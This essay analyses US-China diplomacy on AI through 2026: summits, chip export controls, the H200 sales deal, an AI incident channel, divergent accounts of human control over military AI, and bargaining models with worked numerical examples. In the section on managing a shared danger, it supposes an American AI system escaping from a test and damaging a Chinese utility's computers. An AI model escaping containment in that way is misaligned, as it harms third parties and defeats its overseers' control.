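The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. They announced no agreement and did not hold a second round.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported this in similar words. Neither side gave up much, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance.

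Under President Trump the two countries fought a trade war. China restricted exports of rare earths, and the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. The Heritage Foundation (2026) counts four key Chinese commitments in the White House's account of the truce, covering fentanyl ingredients, rare earths, American chipmakers and soybeans, but not AI safety.

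On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an AI chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2026 limited Chinese customers to half the volume that American customers bought. This limit is the closest thing in the record to a numerical ratio for computing power, but Washington set it alone, for one type of chip, and could change it at any time.

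### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes an aim of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. On AI, the two leaders agreed only to a dialogue between their governments. China's foreign ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found few major new deals and no change in the strategic competition. Chinese scholars at Fudan University likewise saw no easing of the rivalry over chips, models and computing power, but thought both sides still valued communication about AI.

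The talks began on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York. They discussed AI during a meeting on trade, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of the eight items. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

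The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. They agreed to draw up an action plan for strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

The two governments describe these results differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report, reproduces both September texts, which supply the first three rows of the table.

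| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control |

The first difference matters less than it seems, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The title does not mean that the two governments have begun to negotiate about AI far beyond human ability. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI".

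The difference over human control is more important. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picked its own targets in a battle would break the first version of the agreement but might not break the second, as long as a human had ordered the operation. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) is more general. It reports Xi's view of what the two countries ought to do, which is to prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Until the two sides publish a common text, the military commitment depends on one American official's description of it.

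BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which may be the same understanding described differently.

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both governments had promised an exchange for November, but it is unclear whether officials held it as a separate meeting. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still listed it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there, so the two governments may regard the summit as the exchange. If so, the known results of the exchange are the statements about human control.

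The incident channel also lacks basic rules. The White House did not define "incident" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By mid-November neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

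Trump and Xi's next opportunity to negotiate is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that meeting was expected to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce.

### What each side wants

Washington says it wants both to make AI safer and to stay ahead of China. In a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. After Shenzhen, however, he called the American technological lead the best defence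 against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Beijing has used similar language about safety. In China's account of the September talks, Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *Always under human control*, 2026). Beijing also called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). But it wants other things from Washington too. Before the May summit, the Heritage Foundation expected it to seek lower tariffs, easier export controls and a shift in American policy on Taiwan.

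China may also be making a request when it uses the word "respect". Its September list bases relations on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", while the White House's May account included only fairness and reciprocity. In Chinese diplomacy, respect usually includes accepting the Communist Party's rule and Beijing's position on Taiwan. Such a request would fit the view that Beijing cares more about assurances of the Party's survival than about a share of distant resources.

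Each side also portrays the other as needing the talks more. In August, Trump said the United States was "way ahead of number two" in AI (The Morung Express, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). Chinese state media and commentators, cited by Asia Times (2026), said Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Both governments have reasons to make such claims in public. If they also believe them, each will expect better terms than the other is willing to give.

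### Would Washington trade chips for safety?

Given these aims, the obvious exchange would be for the United States to ease its chip controls and for China to accept safety commitments. But Washington kept the controls out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened them, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the chip dispute remained unresolved after the summit.

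Forethought's example shows how much the United States would need the risk of catastrophe to fall in return for selling more chips. It assumes logarithmic utility and a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves each side with 1 unit. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, its expected utility is 4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.88. If selling more chips lowers that chance to 80%, but the commitments it gets in return cut the risk of catastrophe to 10%, its expected utility is 4 × 0.8 × 0.9, which is also 2.88. The United States gains only if the commitments more than halve the risk. China's expected utility rises from 0.32 to 0.72, so it would accept.

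Chinese commitments alone could hardly halve the danger in this case. If the United States is very likely to build the decisive systems, most of the risk comes from American laboratories, which a Chinese promise would not make safer. The exchange would make more sense if both countries accepted the same safety rules, but Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails at home.

In a closer race, more of the danger would come from Chinese systems, but the chips would also hurt the United States more. If each country had an even chance of winning, a drop of ten percentage points in the US chance would leave the United States no better off, even if the commitments removed the danger completely.

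Timing is also a problem, because China would keep the chips if it later broke its promise. Washington could deliver them in small batches, each after an inspection, so that China always had something to lose. That would require inspectors, and the two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident, which is a much simpler question.

### China's proposals for international rules

Beijing has explained its ideas about AI more fully in its international proposals than in its published agreements with Washington. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for testing systems according to their risk, keeping AI under human control and giving developing countries a larger voice. Xi's statement in Shenzhen therefore repeated an established Chinese position and was not a new concession to Trump. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on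 helping poorer countries build AI capacity. A year later China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. In July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times.

These proposals address a gap, because a deal between the two powers would leave out most of the world's people, who would still face the dangers of AI. China's plans at least let other countries take part and offer them some help.

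They also serve Chinese interests. The 2023 initiative opposed technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that describes American export controls. China is also likely to find more support in a forum with many developing countries than in bilateral talks. The initiative contains principles but no binding limits or inspections. It could help set common standards, but as written it would not stop either power from racing to develop advanced AI.

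The Trump administration rejects this approach. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, supported dialogue with China but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. It can get more from China in bilateral talks, where its chips and markets give it the most leverage.

### Bargaining over power

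The trade truce fits the bargaining models fairly well. Each side could hurt the other, China with rare earths and the United States with tariffs and technology controls, and both did better by suspending their threats. The truce was to run for a year, and in September the leaders endorsed an extension that BigGo Finance reports will last only until January 2027. The short duration leaves each side free to ask for better terms if its position improves.

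The two governments propose to cut tariffs on equal amounts of trade, $30 billion of goods in each direction. At 2024 trade levels, that would cover about a fifth of American goods exports to China but only about 7% of China's to the United States. Equal limits on chips can also affect the two countries unequally.

Washington's chip policy is the clearest case of a struggle over relative power, because it affects what each side could achieve without a deal. Keeping the chip controls out of the AI talks also fits the bargaining models' predictions for a confident leader.

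The H200 sales are harder to explain, because a country that cared mainly about p would not normally sell computing power to its rival for cash. Even if Nvidia sold $10 billion of the chips in a year, Washington's 25% would be $2.5 billion, which is trivial next to the federal budget. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. If they were right, the United States was giving up some power now to have more later.

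Beijing may have reasoned the same way. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. A buyer that relied on American chips would be vulnerable whenever Washington changed its rules, as it did that same week. The simplest model, with one prize and a fixed p, predicts that China would buy every chip it could get. A model with several rounds can explain its restraint, though it cannot show whether Beijing made the right choice.

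### Managing a shared danger

The incident channel is different because it gives both sides the same duties whatever their strength. Suppose an American AI system escapes from a test and damages a Chinese electricity company's computers. Suppose also that if Washington keeps quiet, there is a 5% chance that Beijing mistakes the damage for an attack and retaliates, in which case the United States loses 100 units. Warning Beijing lowers that chance to 1% but causes embarrassment, a loss of 2 units. Washington should therefore give the warning, since its expected loss is 3 units with one and 5 without.

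If the warning also revealed a secret system and the harm from sending it were 6, staying silent would be better. The channel may therefore carry the fewest warnings about the most advanced AI, where a misunderstanding could be most dangerous. Beijing would also have to believe the warning, and a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Technical exchanges about testing might help by giving each side some basis for judging the other's explanations.

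The understanding on military decisions could also prevent accidents, such as two automated defence systems escalating a clash before anyone intervened. But keeping a human in the chain of command slows down the side with the faster machines, so if American military AI were well ahead, China would gain more from a strict rule than the United States would. Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", a claim that is easier to maintain while the terms are vague. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a country could take the human out of the system with a software update.

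On 19 November, the leaders of the United States, China and Russia also reached agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). Like the AI channel, such agreements can make accidental war less likely without changing what any of the three countries would gain from winning a race.

### What the models do not explain

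In the models, the country that is behind has more to gain from an agreement and should press for one. China is behind in AI by most measures, yet the United States proposed the incident channel, and China has not publicly asked for a guaranteed share of anything. Beijing may doubt that the race will have a single winner, expect to catch up, or think that asking for guarantees would look weak. The record does not show which explanation is right, but it contains little evidence that China is desperate for a power-sharing deal.

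The models also treat each country as one player, which leaves out disagreements within each government. Treasury Secretary Bessent and the Commerce secretary differed in public over chip restrictions, although Bessent later played this down. Beijing could not easily tell whether the new controls were a bargaining move or a response to American domestic politics. It faces the same uncertainty about any promise Washington makes on chips, because a different faction may control chip policy a year later.

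Trump and Xi's personal relationship also plays a part. Trump calls it "very special," and their three meetings in 2026 have given officials deadlines and a reason to produce results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. Those groups could eventually let the two governments discuss limits or shares. For now, the main decisions expected in Miami concern tariffs.
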